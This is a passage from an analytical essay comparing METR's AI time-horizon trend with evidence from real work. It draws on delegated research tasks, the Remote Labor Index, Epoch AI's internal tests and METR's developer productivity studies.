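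If Anthropic were far ahead of OpenAI and Google, its agents might do much better on real work than theirs. This could explain some of the 133-fold gap, but not the 33-fold gap, which already compares matched models. Anthropic's lead on benchmarks also looks too small for this explanation, since Claude Fable 5.1's three-point advantage in software engineering converts to a factor of only 1.5.

Anthropic has also published a measure, but it can't settle whether the trend matches results on real work. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a task can count even if a human intervened. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not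 releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system, or to make an unworkable idea work. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, regardless of length. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With the typical β of 0.6 per doubling of task length, this cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, while the 50% horizon falls by only a third. If 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

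Impossible tasks could therefore account for a large part of Naam's gap even if they made up well under a fifth of the total. A constant share of them lowers the trend line without changing its slope. But if researchers respond to better agents by trying more speculative ideas, the share will rise and the gap will widen, even if the agents keep improving at the same pace on the tasks that are possible.

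A user still loses time when an agent attempts an impossible task, so an estimate of how useful agents are should include these failures. But they should count in a comparison with METR's chart only if people attempt the same tasks. METR's human baseliners succeeded in only about half of their attempts at its longer tasks, and OpenAI has no equivalent figure for its researchers.

### Paid freelance projects

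The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) avoids the problem of changing requests by using a fixed set of 240 freelance projects. Clients had paid professionals to do these projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and count it as a success if a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

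The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

These scores suggest that agents have a shorter time horizon on real work. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and METR's typical success curve should pass about 75% of 11.5-hour tasks, but GPT-6 Astra passed 21% of the projects. If every project were 11.5 hours long, that score would imply a horizon of about two and a half hours, close to the one implied by OpenAI's data on delegated research. The two estimates may agree partly by chance, because the projects vary widely in length and many depend on visual skills that METR's suite hardly tests.

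The rate of improvement on the index is evidence against the idea that agents improve more slowly at real work. With a β of 0.6, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year equals 5.5 doublings of the time horizon, or one every two to two and a half months. Using the 21% score instead gives a doubling about every three months. Both rates are faster than METR's trend.

A doubling time of three months may be no more typical of real work than METR's pace. Nobody has measured β on these projects, and a flatter or steeper curve would change the doubling time. Agents may also have gained a few skills that many of the projects require, such as checking an image before sending it. The newest scores come from a launch report. Anthropic's best model scored twice as high as the runners-up, so it has a large effect on the slope.

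The index also leaves out some of the messiest work, such as projects that require teamwork or ongoing discussion with the client. A freelancer who can't ask what the client meant has a harder but shorter job than most employees.

### Epoch AI's own work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the organization's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analyzed a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

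Graders who scored the work by hand gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% of the employee standard and Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82%. Under an all-or-nothing rule, both would have scored zero. Depending on the scoring rule, the same results can therefore be reported as models doing most of the job or as models being unable to do it.

The 17-point difference is a reason for caution when estimating ability at work from benchmark scores. The two models were roughly tied on the ECI, so any formula that uses only the index would predict about the same result for both. The test covers one small organization's tasks at one date, so it provides evidence of how well the models performed but not of how fast performance is improving. Running the same tasks on next year's models would begin to measure that rate.

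### METR's studies of developers

Another way to check the trend is to measure whether AI helps people finish their work sooner. METR ran an experiment of this kind in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task.

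The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed they had saved 20%. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took about two hours on average, about twice the 59-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the stronger of the two models.

The result is out of date because those models are far behind current ones, but it is still a useful example of a level error in people's own judgment. It also shows why a model with a one-hour horizon doesn't necessarily save an expert any time. The developers knew their code much better than METR's baseliners knew the code they worked on, and they had to bring the AI's work up to their projects' standards.

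METR began a larger study in August 2025 and published an update the following February, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Ten of the original developers took part again, along with 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

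METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit because of which developers and tasks were included. More developers than before declined to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others. If AI halves the time on some tasks and saves none on the rest, and developers withhold the tasks it speeds up, the study will find no benefit.

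This bias grows as AI improves, because developers give up more by working without it. A series of such studies would therefore make progress look slower than it was. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only weak evidence of how much. METR was also exploring other methods, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

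METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids the problem by giving every participant AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

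Nobody in the pilot could choose an easier task or refuse to work without AI, so its comparison between the two models is cleaner than any in the company data. But the pilot covers only one task, and its outcome, a script's running time, is easy for a computer to measure. Repeating the design with work that needs judgment would better test whether benchmark gains carry over to real work.
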